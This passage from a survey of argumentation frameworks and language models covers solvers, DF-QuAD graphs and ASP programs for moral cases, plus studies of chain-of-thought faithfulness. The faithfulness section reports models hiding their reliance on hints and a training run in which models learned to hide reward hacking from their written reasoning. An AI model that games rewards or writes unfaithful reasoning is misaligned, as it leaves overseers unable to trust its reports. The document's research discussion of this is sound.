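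All of Claude Sonnet 5.5's failures were answers that broke the required form. The six models tested failed 1,054 times in total, and in only 36 of those cases did a model give an acceptable kind of answer with the wrong consequences. Most of the other failures broke the rules for answers or ran out of space. In ArgGYM, by contrast, most failed analyses contained a mistake in reasoning.

The perfect scores are weaker evidence than they seem, because a simple search program also solves all 336 problems. Suppose a theory predicts that birds fly, and someone observes a penguin that doesn't. An exception for that one penguin would pass the test because it removes the wrong prediction and leaves the rest of the theory intact, but the theory would still predict that every other penguin flies. Cooper and colleagues are developing a version of the test in which an exception must cover the right group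 of cases. Only 36 of the present problems require exceptions, so the results give little indication of how the newest models would handle ArgGYM's longer and more complex theories.

### When to hand the problem to a solver

If a theory is already in formal notation, there is little reason to let a language model compute the statuses, because a solver applies the definitions exactly. A solver is most useful for weakest-link comparisons, long derivations and possible ties, where the models made many of their mistakes.

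A case written in English must be translated into a formal theory before a solver can label its claims, and how best to divide the work depends on which step the model does worse. Gemini 3.8 Flash translated 99.2% of ArgGYM's descriptions correctly but labelled every claim correctly in only 61.7% of theories, so it should translate and leave the labelling to a solver. Qwen3.5-35B-A3B translated only 12.5% of descriptions correctly and labelled every claim correctly in 39.2% of theories. A solver using its translations would mostly compute the exact consequences of the wrong theory. These figures come from different problems, so they are only a rough guide.

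A solver would also help with revision, because it recomputes every status when a new fact is added, uninfluenced by its earlier answer. GPT-5-mini could have classified a fact as weakening the hypothesis, and the solver could then have withdrawn the conclusion. The model would still have to identify exactly what the new fact attacks, not just that it weakens something.

Models are better suited to searching for objections, since a solver can check whatever they find. Gemini 3.8 Flash defeated the justified claim in 99.2% of the problems that required it, and the engine confirmed each success. A model's own calculation may also be good enough for a first look at a small problem with few priorities, if a mistake would do little harm or somebody will check the answer.

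The translation step is the main uncertainty in this advice. ArgGYM's English descriptions come from sentence templates written to express premises, rules and priorities. A counsellor's notes would leave many of these implicit. For instance, a translator would have to decide whether "he says it's from a play" is a rebuttal or an undercutter.

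## Can a language model's ethical argument be translated into a graph that a program evaluates?

A solver needs arguments to work on, and several research groups now use a language model to supply them. Han, Xiong and Ma (2026), in *Incorporating argumentation frameworks for LLM decision-making*, divide the resulting systems into four stages:

1. A model writes arguments, or extracts them from a text, and labels which of them attack or support which.
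2. A model or a fixed rule gives them strengths or priorities.
3. A program computes each argument's final strength or status.
4. A rule or another model turns the result into a decision.

The third stage is ordinary calculation. It uses the model's output from the first two stages without checking it, so a moral case is most likely to go wrong in those earlier stages.

### From a claim to a number

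Freedman, Dejl and colleagues (2024), in *Argumentative Large Language Models for Explainable and Contestable Claim Verification*, describe ArgLLM, a system that several later ones build on. Given a claim, it works as follows:

1. A language model writes one short argument for the claim and one against it, unless it finds nothing convincing to write.
2. Optionally, the model does the same for each of those two arguments, which makes a tree of seven.
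3. In separate prompts, the model rates how compelling each argument is, from 0 to 100%. This rating is the argument's *base score*. The claim itself either starts at a neutral 0.5 or gets a base score from the model too.
4. A program computes the final strengths, starting with the outermost arguments and ending with the claim. If the claim ends above 0.5 the answer is "true", and otherwise it is "false".

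The tree is a *weighted argument graph*, in which arrows can stand for support as well as attack and each argument has a number for its strength. The formula for the final strengths, called DF-QuAD, first combines all the attackers of an argument into one number and all its supporters into another. If the attackers have strengths v₁ to vₙ, their combined strength is

1 − (1 − v₁) × … × (1 − vₙ),

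or 0 if there are none, and the same goes for supporters. Let b be the argument's base score, a the combined attack and s the combined support. The final strength is then

- b − b × (a − s) if the attack is at least as strong as the support, and
- b + (1 − b) × (s − a) if the support is stronger.

Suppose the claim that the counsellor should warn her client's neighbour starts at 0.5. The client's threat supports the claim with a strength of 0.6, and the explanation that his message was a line from a play attacks it with a strength of 0.8. The attack exceeds the support by 0.2, so the claim ends at 0.5 − 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.4, and the counsellor should stay silent. Adding the theatre's statement that the client is in no play, which attacks the explanation with a strength of 0.9, reduces the explanation's strength to 0.8 − 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.08. The support now exceeds the attack by 0.52, so the claim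 ends at 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.52 = 0.76, and she should warn the neighbour.

In this graded form of reinstatement, an argument with one attacker regains a share d of its lost strength when a defender of strength d attacks that attacker. A defender of strength 0.6 would therefore reproduce the recovery of about 60% that Rahwan and colleagues found.

However, a tree cannot represent two arguments that attack each other, and its numerical scores have no "undecided" status. If the reasons for and against a warning balance exactly, the claim stays at 0.5. Freedman and colleagues would count that as "false", whereas Han and colleagues, who treat 0.5 as enough, would count it as "true". This hardly matters for a factual quiz, but in a moral dilemma the choice between "more than 0.5" and "at least 0.5" would decide what the counsellor does, as the burden of proof decides a tied trial.

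### Contesting one decision

When someone tells a chatbot that its reasoning is wrong, it may improve its answer or repeat it. Freedman and colleagues wanted a firmer kind of *contestability*, in which a person changes a specific part of the graph and the program recomputes the result.

They count an argument as *pro* if the path from it to the claim contains an even number of attacks, and as *con* if the number is odd. The theatre's statement is pro, because it attacks an attack. They then prove two properties of DF-QuAD:

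- Raising the base score of a pro argument never lowers the claim's strength, and raising that of a con argument never raises it.
- Adding a pro argument never lowers the claim's strength, and adding a con argument never raises it.

In one example, the system wrongly rejected a claim because of an attacking argument with a score of 0.9. A user who spotted the bad reasoning in that argument could change the answer to "true" by lowering the argument's score to 0.5.

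The properties guarantee only that a correction won't push the claim the wrong way, and it may have no effect. For example, if the claim already has an attacker of strength 1, further attackers change nothing. (Another formula, called quadratic energy, satisfies stricter versions of both properties.) The properties also hold for bad corrections. A client who wanted the counsellor to stay silent could lower the theatre's score from 0.9 to 0.2, and the claim would fall from 0.76 to 0.48.

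*ArgLLM-App* (Dejl, Gorur and Toni, 2026) turns the method into a website where users can adjust each argument's base score with a slider, add attackers and supporters, or upload documents for the model to draw on. The site generates at most two layers of arguments, to avoid overloading users, but allows up to four attackers and four supporters per argument.

More breadth brings back double counting. Suppose that, before anyone hears from the theatre, the model states the client's threat twice in different words, each time with a strength of 0.6. The combined support is 1 − 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.84, which exceeds the play's 0.8, so the claim rises from 0.4 to 0.52 and the verdict changes. *ARGORA* (Jin, Kim and colleagues, 2026), a system in which several models debate a question, discards a new argument if its wording is too similar to that of its neighbours in the graph. This catches paraphrases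 but would probably miss two differently worded reasons that rest on the same harm, such as the niece's hunger and her enjoyment of the cake.

### How accurate are the verdicts?

Freedman and colleagues tested ArgLLM on three sets of 500 claims, half of them true. TruthfulClaim has claims about common misconceptions, StrategyClaim has claims that take several steps of reasoning to check, and MedClaim has claims based on medical exam questions. The table gives some results for trees with a single layer of arguments.

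| Model and test | Direct answer | Step-by-step reasoning | ArgLLM, claim starts at 0.5 | ArgLLM, model scores the claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixtral, TruthfulClaim | 77% | 76% | 72% | 81% |
| GPT-4o mini, TruthfulClaim | 78% | 79% | 74% | 81% |
| GPT-4o mini, StrategyClaim | 77% | 75% | 66% | 74% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo, MedClaim | 67% | 67% | 56% | 57% |
| GPT-4o, MedClaim | 85% | 85% | 74% | 83% |

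Freedman and colleagues conclude that ArgLLM performs about as well as step-by-step reasoning and is easier to explain and contest. That is fair for the last column, with exceptions such as GPT-3.5 Turbo, but those results depend on the score the model itself gives the claim. Letting the model score the claim improved single-layer accuracy in 21 of the 22 combinations of model and test, and nothing in the graph explains that score. If the model gives a claim 0.9, the attack has to exceed the support by almost 0.45 to change the verdict. On a moral question, a high score for the claim that the counsellor should warn the neighbour could outweigh every argument in the graph. A user could change the score but would have no stated reasons for it to dispute.

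Those models were from 2023 and 2024. In November 2026, Han and colleagues reported tests of a recent model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, on 2,186 questions about debates. Without a graph, the model answered 74.4% correctly. Using ArgLLM, with claims starting at 0.5, it answered 65.7% correctly with one layer of arguments and 64.6% with two.

Han and colleagues then built a version for debates, in which the model writes arguments from each speaker's point of view and scores each argument separately from its link to the next one. A second model, designed to choose between fixed answers, scores the claim. This version reached 78.4% accuracy, compared with 77.0% for the second model alone. When the second model was at least 80% confident, the graph corrected 25 of its errors but introduced 33 new ones, so the graph was useful mainly in uncertain cases. The calculation did contribute something, since accuracy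 was only 75.1% when a language model judged from the same graph and scores instead.

Nearly all of this evidence concerns facts. Some of the debates were on moral questions, but the correct answer was whichever side had won over more of the audience. In the debate on whether to accept performance-enhancing drugs in competitive sport, that was the side in favour. A graph can predict this result and still be a poor guide to whether athletes should take drugs. Emotional anecdotes, for instance, may deserve a high score when predicting which side will persuade an audience and a low one when deciding the moral question.

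### Writing rules instead of scores

A model can also translate a text into rules with exceptions, which need no scores. Ishay and Lee (2026), in *LLMs as ASP Programmers*, have models write programs in answer set programming, the non-monotonic method that Lim and colleagues used for traffic rules. As in Prolog, "not" means "there is no proof that". Much of the counsellor's case takes two rules:

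- warn if message and not excused
- excused if play and not denied

Given only the message, the program outputs "warn". Adding the play removes that verdict, and then adding the denial restores it, as in the earlier formalisms.

In LLM+ASP, a solver runs the program the model has written and returns either its answers or an error message. The model then revises the program or accepts it. Across five models and a range of puzzles, planning problems and reasoning tests, average accuracy rose from 51.3% without the solver to 78.0% with it. When the model could not revise its program, accuracy was only 54.6%, so most of the gain came from the revisions.

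The choice of logic also affects accuracy. Ishay and Lee also had the models write for a solver that uses ordinary monotonic logic. On questions about what holds in every acceptable outcome of a set of default rules, accuracy was 92.9% with answer set programming and 35.8% with the monotonic solver, close to the 33.3% expected from guessing. The monotonic solver mostly returned "unknown" because it could not assume that there was no exception. On BoardgameQA, where priorities are explicit, the models did slightly better on their own (84.7%) than with LLM+ASP (82.4%).

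A solver is good at catching syntax errors. On three sets of puzzles, revision cut the number of final programs that would not run because of a syntax error from 360 to 18. The number that ran but gave a wrong answer rose slightly, from 117 to 127, probably because fixing the syntax exposed other mistakes. If a model left "and not denied" out of the counsellor's second rule, the program would run without an error and conclude that she should stay silent whatever the theatre said. Models often miss such mistakes in their own work. Of the programs that each model accepted, 5% gave wrong answers for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 37% for DeepSeek V3.

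In LLM-ASPIC+, by Fang and colleagues, a language model makes the final decision. According to Han and colleagues, the system extracts priorities between rules from the text, computes the grounded extension and passes it to a model as guidance.

Han and colleagues tested whether models use such guidance well on claims with conflicting evidence from the web. One claim was that a very spicy pepper had burned a hole in a man's oesophagus. A headline reported a burn, but the article beneath it said that the man had torn his oesophagus by vomiting. A model gave the article a credibility of 0.62 and the headline 0.40, so the article attacked the headline and defeated it. A second model had answered "yes" when given only the passages, but correctly answered "no" when it also received their credibility scores and the list of accepted passages.

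| What the model received with the passages | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Nothing more | 78.2% |
| Credibility scores | 78.5% |
| Acceptance labels | 76.7% |
| Both | 80.3% |

So the labels helped only when combined with the scores they were based on, and were slightly harmful alone. Han and colleagues ran this comparison on only one dataset, and the differences were small. The grounded extension contained every passage for 73% of the claims in that dataset, and for 82% and 94% in two others, so the labels could not have helped with those claims. The method also creates no attack between contradictory passages with equal credibility, so it labels both as accepted. If the counsellor's client and the theatre were equally credible, a model would receive both of their stories labelled as accepted.

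### Contesting a whole policy

Correcting an ArgLLM graph changes only one decision, because the model writes a new graph for the next similar case and may repeat the mistake. *Argumentation for Explainable and Globally Contestable Decision Support with LLMs* (Dejl, Williams and Toni, 2026) describes ArgEval, a system that keeps corrections for later cases. A model reads policy documents and builds one general graph for each possible decision. Each argument in the graph has a condition for when it applies. For a new case, the model only extracts the facts. The program then drops the arguments whose conditions the facts don't meet and applies DF-QuAD to the rest.

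Dejl and colleagues tested ArgEval on treatments for glioblastoma, an aggressive brain tumour. They used four sets of clinical guidelines as the policy documents and 360 invented patients as the cases, with nine possible treatments for each patient. For one elderly patient, ArgEval ranked two unsuitable treatments, high-dose radiotherapy and surgery, above a suitable one. To correct the radiotherapy ranking, they adjusted the scores of the arguments for and against it. The model had also failed to recognise that a tumour in the thalamus rules out surgery, so they clarified the descriptions of two facts it had to extract. These corrections raised ArgEval's agreement with the expert-reviewed labels from 80.1% to 87.8% across all patients.

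The corrections prompted by one patient's case produced an impressive improvement, but the test was favourable. The patients differed in only five respects, one of which was irrelevant to treatment, so many of them resembled that patient. The same language model working directly from the guidelines also scored 87.8%. Errors in a shared graph also spread as efficiently as corrections. Depending on the settings, ArgEval's initial agreement with the labels ranged from 44% to 88%.

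A counselling service could use the same method on its confidentiality policy. After a complaint about a client who threatened to throw eggs, it might add the condition "the harm would be serious" to the argument for warning people, and every later case would follow the new rule. But the right to contest a policy needs more control than the right to contest a single decision, because a client who removes the duty to warn from the general graph also removes it for people threatened by other clients.

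### Missed premises and mislabelled edges

To build a graph from an existing text, a model has to find the premises and conclusions and work out how they are connected. *ArgBench* (Ajjour, Quensel and colleagues, 2026) combines 33 older datasets into 46 tasks, 16 of which concern this kind of extraction. It scores models by F1, which is 1 if a model finds everything it should and nothing else. The best model, GPT-4.1, averaged 0.54 on the extraction tasks when given no examples and 0.60 when given four.

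GPT-4.1 is now an old model, and the scoring is strict. In tasks that require marking passages, a passage counts only if its boundaries match exactly. The average also combines very different errors, so it doesn't show how often a model misses a premise or mistakes an attack for support. Still, it suggests that nobody should rely on extracted graphs without checking them.

Some checks on an argument graph are easy for a program. In *On the LLM Verification for Argument Graph Generation*, Bąba and Chudziak (2026) had Gemini 3.7 Flash review graphs that people had drawn for 112 short texts, along with copies damaged by, for instance, deleting a required entry or making two arguments support each other in a circle. For each kind of damage, the model caught at least 96% of cases in at least one of three attempts. But it also objected to 11 of the 112 undamaged graphs, and sometimes gave a different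 verdict when shown the same graph again. A simple program made neither mistake and took about a millisecond.

The reviewer wrongly flagged 13.8% of the correct graphs that contained exceptions and 5.6% of the correct graphs that didn't. In some cases it treated a premise that blocks an argument as one that supports it. This is the most serious error for a case like the counsellor's, which depends on an undercutter.

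The simple program can't detect this kind of error, because a graph with a support arrow where an attack belongs is still well-formed. Bąba and Chudziak point out that nothing in systems like ArgLLM checks the labels on the arrows or the base scores. They propose running a solver as a further check and flagging any graph in which the author's main conclusion is defeated or undecided. If an essay concludes that the counsellor should warn the neighbour, but its graph implies that the counsellor should stay silent, then either the model translated the essay badly or the essay's argument is bad, and somebody still has to read the essay to find out which.

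The worked example shows how much one error can matter. In the correct graph, the claim that she should warn the neighbour ended at 0.76.

| Change to the graph | Final strength | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.76 | Warn |
| The play is missing | 0.80 | Warn |
| The threat is missing | 0.46 | Stay silent |
| The theatre's denial is missing | 0.40 | Stay silent |
| The denial supports the play instead of attacking it | 0.31 | Stay silent |
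| The promise of confidentiality also attacks the claim, at 0.7 | 0.44 | Stay silent |

Real graphs can be just as fragile. In the debate about drugs in sport, the system built by Han and colleagues gave the correct answer with a strength of 0.526. When Han and colleagues set the weights of two second-layer attacks to zero, the strength fell to 0.492 and the answer became wrong.

To measure this sensitivity, Jin and colleagues' ARGORA deletes one arrow at a time, recomputes the result and ranks the arrows by how much the result changed. In the counsellor's graph, deleting the theatre's attack on the play lowers the claim's score by 0.36, while deleting the play's attack on the claim raises it by only 0.04. Someone with time to check only one arrow should therefore check the theatre's attack on the play.

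This method can rank only the arrows that are in the graph. The promise of confidentiality, which started the case, was not in the worked example, because ArgLLM allows each argument only one attacker and the argument about the play already filled that position. Deleting arrows would not reveal the omission. A user who noticed it could add the promise, and the properties that Freedman and colleagues proved guarantee that adding it would not strengthen the case for a warning.

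### Why ethics is harder to formalise than mathematics

Mathematicians face the same translation problem, and AI has made major progress on it. In October 2026 the company Axiom Math announced that AI agents had produced a computer-checked version of the classification of finite simple groups, a human proof of about 15,000 pages. A proof checker accepts a proof only if every step follows, so people need to read only the formal statement of the theorem and the definitions it uses, rather than compare all those pages with the formal version. Mathematicians generally agree on what the statement and definitions should be.

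A reader has to check all of an ethical argument, because a mistake in any premise, arrow or score in its graph can change the verdict. Readers may also disagree about what the original argument was.

Pirozelli, Rocha and colleagues note in *An LLM-Based System for Argument Mining* (2026) that one argument can have several representations. Their system extracts premises and conclusions from a text, uses a model to supply unstated premises, and classifies each attack as a rebuttal or an undercutter. Their main example is a short passage in which a teacher "will have to approve all students" because the college's board doesn't want to lose their fees. The system adds the premise that the teacher is "obliged or compelled" to follow the board's priorities.

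Those two words produce different arguments. If the board can compel the teacher, the passage is a prediction about what will happen. If the teacher is obliged to obey, it may be a claim about what the teacher ought to do. The objection that it is dishonest to pass failing students would apply only to the second argument. The context suggests the prediction, since the author seems to be complaining about the college, but a model that interpreted "will have to" as a duty would produce an equally tidy graph.

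Asking the author would often resolve an ambiguity in the argument. If the author is a language model, one can ask it to restate its argument with every premise explicit, but the restated argument may not be the one that produced its answer. One can also encode each plausible reading and compute them all. If the counsellor's notes leave it unclear whether the play is an undercutter or a rebuttal, a program can evaluate both graphs. If both support silence, the ambiguity does not change the recommendation in this case. If they differ, someone should ask the counsellor what she meant before acting on either result.

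## Does a model's written argument show what produced its verdict?

A language model could give the counsellor a faultless argument for warning her client's neighbour even if it recommended the warning only because the message contained violent words. If so, it would also recommend a warning about the next message with violent words, even if the client who wrote that one was rehearsing a play.

*Faithfulness* is the degree to which a model's stated reasons are the ones that produced its answer, whether or not those reasons are good. For example, a model might recommend a warning because it treats every client who complains about a neighbour as dangerous. If it gives that as its reason, its argument is faithful but bad.

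How much it matters what produced a model's verdict depends on what someone wants from the model. Galatolo, Rappuoli and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Ethical Alignment*, point out that the validity of the reasoning behind ethical advice doesn't depend on where the advice came from. A counsellor with one decision to make can therefore judge the argument on its merits without knowing what produced the verdict. A developer who wants to know how the model will treat the next thousand clients does need to know, because she can use the argument to predict those verdicts only if it produces them.

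### What a faithful argument would have to do

Many models write out a *chain of thought*, a passage of reasoning, before they answer. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026) proposes that such reasoning is faithful only if its steps are causally relevant and the conclusion causally depends on them. One test is to replace a step with its negation. If the counsellor's model still recommends a warning after "the theatre says he is in no play" becomes "the theatre says he is in a play", that step probably did not affect the recommendation. The test can mislead when a verdict has several sufficient reasons. If the client had also told his brother that he meant the threat, a model with faithful reasoning could correctly recommend a warning despite the change.

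*Position* (2026), a paper on making models more self-consistent, describes a test of a model's stated reasoning. Researchers take the factor the model called decisive, change it in the question, and check whether the model's new answer is the one its earlier reasoning implied.

*CASE* (2026) gives a stricter definition. Let z be the instruction, x the written reasoning and y the answer. The process is faithful if the instruction affects the answer only through the reasoning:

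p(y | z, x) = p(y | x).

In other words, once we know the reasoning, also knowing the instruction doesn't help us predict the answer. An ordinary language model doesn't guarantee this, since it can still use the instruction while writing its answer. But if we cut off that access from the start of training, so that the reasoning alone has to determine the answer, the model may learn to write reasoning that simply reveals the answer.

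### Evidence on written reasoning

The best-known experiments plant a hint in the question, such as a remark suggesting a particular answer. If the hint changes a model's answer, faithful reasoning should mention it. Anthropic's *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* (2025) applied this test to reasoning models of the time, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet. According to the review in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026), the written reasoning of such models disclosed reliance on a hint less than 20% of the time.

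Models also give doubtful reasons when nobody has planted anything. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) cites models that answered "yes" to both "Is X greater than Y?" and "Is Y greater than X?" It also describes a model that had to write a story about two shows of its choice from a list of 14. The model chose *Phineas and Ferb* every time and gave the show's popularity as its reason. The paper classes this explanation as missing the real cause.

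In *Project Ariadne* (2026), researchers forced an AI agent to accept a premise denying that people cause global warming. Its final answer barely changed, scoring 0.97 for similarity to the original. The paper concludes that the reasoning was a justification added afterwards. A kinder interpretation is that the agent recognised the premise as false and disregarded it, which is better than believing it. But the written premise still didn't support the conclusion, so a reader couldn't have learned from the reasoning where the answer came from.

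Even an endorsement with no argument behind it can change a model's verdict on a moral question. Kim and Flanigan (2026), in *Right or Wrong, Models Comply*, told nine models, including GPT-4o, that experts or most people favoured the other answer. On average, the models abandoned 37% of the moral answers that had matched the benchmark. Prompting them to reason step by step made them more compliant.

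Researchers cited in *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) found that a model's written reasoning tends to be faithful when the model needs it to get the answer, but that a model that has already settled on an answer may keep writing for a long time. In ethics, a model probably needs written steps to work out a long chain of priorities, but it can say whether to warn a threatened neighbour without them, so any argument it adds to that verdict may have played no part in producing it.

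Training can make the problem worse. Developers try to discourage *reward hacking*, in which a model uses shortcuts to earn a high score without doing the task properly. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted by Cheng (2026) in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, analyses a small training run that put direct pressure on what the model wrote in its reasoning. The run was not part of any production model. Words associated with hacking became 61% rarer over the run, but signs of hacking in the solutions became 26% more common. The share of hacks that the model did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

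In a comparable run without this pressure on the reasoning, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant, which is good evidence that the pressure caused the model to stop mentioning it. The same could happen with moral reasons. If a developer penalised a model for writing that a warning would protect the counselling service from a lawsuit, the model might still recommend the warning but write about the neighbour's safety instead.

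### The facsimile problem

Haas and colleagues (2026), in *Nature*, distinguish moral *performance* from moral *competence*. Henselmans, Prinzhorn and Libert (2026) explain in *Measuring AI Accountability Through Argumentation Analysis* that performance means producing morally appropriate outputs, and competence means producing them based on morally relevant considerations. For example, a model that reacts only to violent words performs well as long as every message containing them is a real threat.

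The *facsimile problem* is that a model's architecture does not guarantee that the process behind a moral answer resembles the moral reasoning in the answer. Haas and colleagues therefore recommend tests that try to expose imitation. A University of Alabama at Birmingham news story gives organ transplant allocation as an example of where this would matter. Developers cannot test a model on every future patient, so they would want evidence that it responds to the right features of a case.

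*Discerning What Matters*, by Kilov, Hendy and colleagues, uses the terms differently. It defines moral competence as the ability to act in accordance with moral principles. Read literally, this means a model could be morally competent even if those principles were not among its reasons for acting.

### Asking a model the critical questions

Henselmans and colleagues look for imitation by cross-examining the model. Their method uses the argument schemes of Douglas Walton, Chris Reed and Fabrizio Macagno, each of which has its own critical questions. Suppose someone argues from consequences that the counsellor should warn the neighbour because otherwise the client may hurt her. A critic should ask how likely the harm is, what the evidence for it is, and whether a warning would also have bad consequences. If the argument is from an established rule, the critic might instead ask whether the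 case is an exception. In formal argumentation terms, a critical question shows where an opponent could undermine a premise, undercut an inference or rebut the conclusion.

The study has four phases:

1. A model reads a moral dilemma and gives a verdict in its own words. The researchers separate the reasoning it wrote beforehand from the justification it gives the user.
2. A judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, identifies the most prominent scheme in each text, normally from a list of 13, and adapts that scheme's critical questions to the dilemma.
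3. The model answers the questions, once for its reasoning and once for its justification.
4. Two judges, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4, score each defence.

The judges use criteria from the philosopher Trudy Govier, who holds that premises should be acceptable, relevant to the conclusion and sufficient to support it. They mark each criterion as unmet, partly met or fully met, both for individual answers and for the whole defence. A utilitarian and a defender of strict duties can therefore both score well.

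Henselmans and colleagues gave nine models 200 high-ambiguity dilemmas from the MoralChoice benchmark. After exclusions, this produced 6,778 scored defences, counting each judge's scores separately. On the scale below, 0.5 means that a defence partly met the criteria on average.

| Model | Average score | Defences that failed at least one criterion | Same scheme in reasoning and justification |
|---|---|---|---|
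| GPT-5.4 | 0.89 | 1.0% | Unknown |
| Kimi K2.6 | 0.83 | 11.3% | 77.0% |
| GLM 5.1 | 0.80 | 7.5% | 78.5% |
| Qwen 3.6 Plus | 0.80 | 3.3% | 79.0% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0.79 | 4.3% | 78.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.79 | 54.8% | 62.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.75 | 10.3% | 79.5% |
| Mistral Large 2512 | 0.74 | 12.8% | 66.5% |
| Llama 3.3 | 0.71 | 50.6% | 58.0% |

The judges agreed 89.6% of the time on whether a defence had failed any criterion, and people settled the other 352 cases. Failures were rare, so agreement would have been high even by chance. Two judges who each failed 18% of defences at random would agree about 70% of the time. The judges disagreed most about the two models with the most failures, on 29% of Claude's defences and 30% of Llama's. Llama's problems were partly technical, because it often omitted the marker that separated its reasoning from its answer.

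Claude was also a judge, so it assessed its own defences. But GPT-5.4 found those defences insufficient about as often as Claude did, so the result isn't just due to Claude judging itself harshly.

### Is it a fault to qualify a claim?

When the models struggled to answer the critical questions, they mostly qualified their claims and seldom withdrew them. Only 2.1% of the scored defences contradicted or abandoned the original argument. Defences with weak grounds were about as long as those with strong grounds, but contained about 50% more words like "might" and "perhaps" than the other defences.

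Walton and Erik Krabbe thought a discussion becomes pointless if a participant avoids commitment whenever a difficulty appears, or never retracts anything. Henselmans and colleagues see evasion in the models' answers but doubt that the scores can identify a fault. The scores show that a model narrowed its claim, but not whether it was right to do so. If someone affected by the decision were present, a concession could be a legitimate step towards agreement.

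Their doubt is reasonable, because a defeasible conclusion should give way to exceptions. Suppose a model advises the counsellor to warn the neighbour. Asked whether the client meant what he wrote, it replies that she should do so only if the threat is credible. It may have identified an undercutter that it should have mentioned earlier, or it may be qualifying its advice so that nobody can dispute it. To find out, one could ask what would make the threat credible and whether this message qualifies. The model has revised its advice if it can answer, and has evaded the question if it just adds another "perhaps". Until somebody separates revisions from evasions, Claude's 54.8% can't be read as a measure of bad moral reasoning.

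### When the argument changes on its way to the reader

For each of the eight models with readable reasoning, the argument scheme in the reasoning differed from the one in the justification on at least a fifth of dilemmas, and for Llama on 42%. Most texts of both kinds used *value-based practical reasoning*, which recommends an action because it promotes a value. But arguments from consequences appeared in about 8% of the reasoning texts and about 16% of the justifications. Henselmans and colleagues suggest that consequences are easier to defend in a short text for a reader. Someone who saw only the justifications would overestimate how often these models' reasoning appeals to consequences.

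A change of scheme doesn't prove that the reasoning changed. "Warn her, because her safety matters" and "warn her, because otherwise he may hurt her" belong to different schemes but could express the same thought. The judge also had to choose a single scheme for texts that may have contained several. Only one judge assigned these labels, so the 89.6% agreement doesn't apply to them, and some of the differences may come from inconsistent labelling.

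The models defended their reasoning slightly better than their justifications, by at most 0.037 on any criterion. This may be an artefact of the procedure, because a model could see both texts when defending its reasoning but only the justification when defending its justification.

The researchers could not read the original reasoning of three of the nine models. OpenAI encrypts the reasoning of GPT-5.4, the highest-scoring model, so nobody outside the company can compare it with the model's justifications. Anthropic and Google supply only summaries for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and these may be unfaithful to the original reasoning.

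Henselmans and colleagues conclude that the models' performance on these dilemmas refutes the strong form of the facsimile hypothesis, which holds that an imitation of moral argument should collapse when someone challenges its specific steps. This seems too generous, because critical questions are standard and predictable, and a system that can imitate a moral argument can presumably imitate the replies as well. A useful control would be to make each model defend the verdict it had rejected. If it scored just as well, a good defence would be evidence of skill in arguing but not of what produced the verdict. The researchers also report that the same models fail tests of coherence when they have to act on moral verdicts.

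The dilemmas also come from a single benchmark and include no non-Western material, and no one in the conversation stands to lose from the decision.

### High-minded language

In *Reasoning or Rhetoric?*, Kasat, Singh and colleagues (2026) suspect that models have learned the language of moral maturity without the reasoning. They gave 13 models six classic dilemmas, including whether a man may steal a drug to save his dying wife. Each model answered three times under each of three prompts, which produced over 600 responses. Other models assigned each response to one of Lawrence Kohlberg's six stages of moral development. People at the lowest stages think about punishment and self-interest, those in the middle about social expectations and rules, and those at the top about abstract principles.

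The judges put 86% of the responses in the top two stages and 10% at stage 4. Among people, about 20% are in the top two stages and about half are at stage 4. Even the smallest model averaged above stage 5, and asking models to reason step by step or to play a moral philosopher made no significant difference. Kasat and colleagues call this pattern *moral ventriloquism*.

Scoring at a high stage on every dilemma is weak evidence of ventriloquism, though. A human philosopher might also appeal to principles in all six cases, yet reason quite differently about theft than about lying to a patient. Kasat and colleagues acknowledge that Kohlberg's top stages resemble what developers train models to write, and that the judges had similar training.

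Kasat and colleagues put more weight on *moral decoupling*, in which a model gives a stage 5 or 6 justification for an action that fits stage 3 or 4. The gap was largest in GPT-OSS-120B, Llama 4 Scout and Qwen3-80B, although reasons and actions were strongly associated across all models. But Kohlberg's stages classify people's reasons, and people at any stage can favour or oppose stealing the drug, so it is doubtful that an action has a stage of its own. Decoupling would be clearer if a model's premises supported one action and the model then recommended another. Kasat and colleagues accept that their claim about what lies behind the language would need evidence from inside the models.

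### From a value to a verdict

Galatolo and colleagues examine the quality of individual steps. Their benchmark, AMAeval, splits a moral argument into two steps. The model first derives a precept for the situation from an abstract value, then checks whether the consequences of an action satisfy it. In one example, a terminally ill patient wants a doctor's help to die. The precept is to uphold the sanctity of life, derived from the value of sanctity, and helping the patient die violates it.

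Checking the action against the precept is deductive. Deriving the precept is *abductive*, which means looking for something that would explain or imply what one has assumed, here a way of acting that would count as respecting sanctity. The abductive step largely settles the verdict, because someone who thought that respect for life included sparing people a terrible death would derive a different precept and could deduce the opposite conclusion just as correctly.

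Galatolo and colleagues tested 18 versions of open models from the Gemma, Llama, Phi and Qwen families, first on judging arguments that people had already rated and then on writing their own. Qwen 2.5-32B had the highest overall score, 62.19 out of 100.

| Qwen 2.5-32B | Deriving a precept | Applying a precept |
|---|---|---|
| Agrees with people's ratings of an argument | 39.4% | 70.7% |
| Writes an argument that the grader accepts | 70.1% | 96.7% |

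Galatolo and colleagues conclude that abductive reasoning is harder for models. The first row exaggerates the difference, because people rated derivations on a five-point scale but had only two options for applications. The second row is a fairer comparison, but the grader was a small trained model that was right only 75% of the time on test examples of each kind. Galatolo and colleagues also left out reasoning models, saying that their reasoning often resembles a stream of consciousness. Because of this omission, the scores are weak evidence about the systems people use today.

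### Is a solver's verdict faithful by construction?

One reply is to have the language model write a graph of arguments and a solver compute the verdict from it. The graph must then be what produced the verdict. This satisfies the definition in *CASE*, because the solver never receives the original question, so the question's violent wording can't affect how it computes the verdict.

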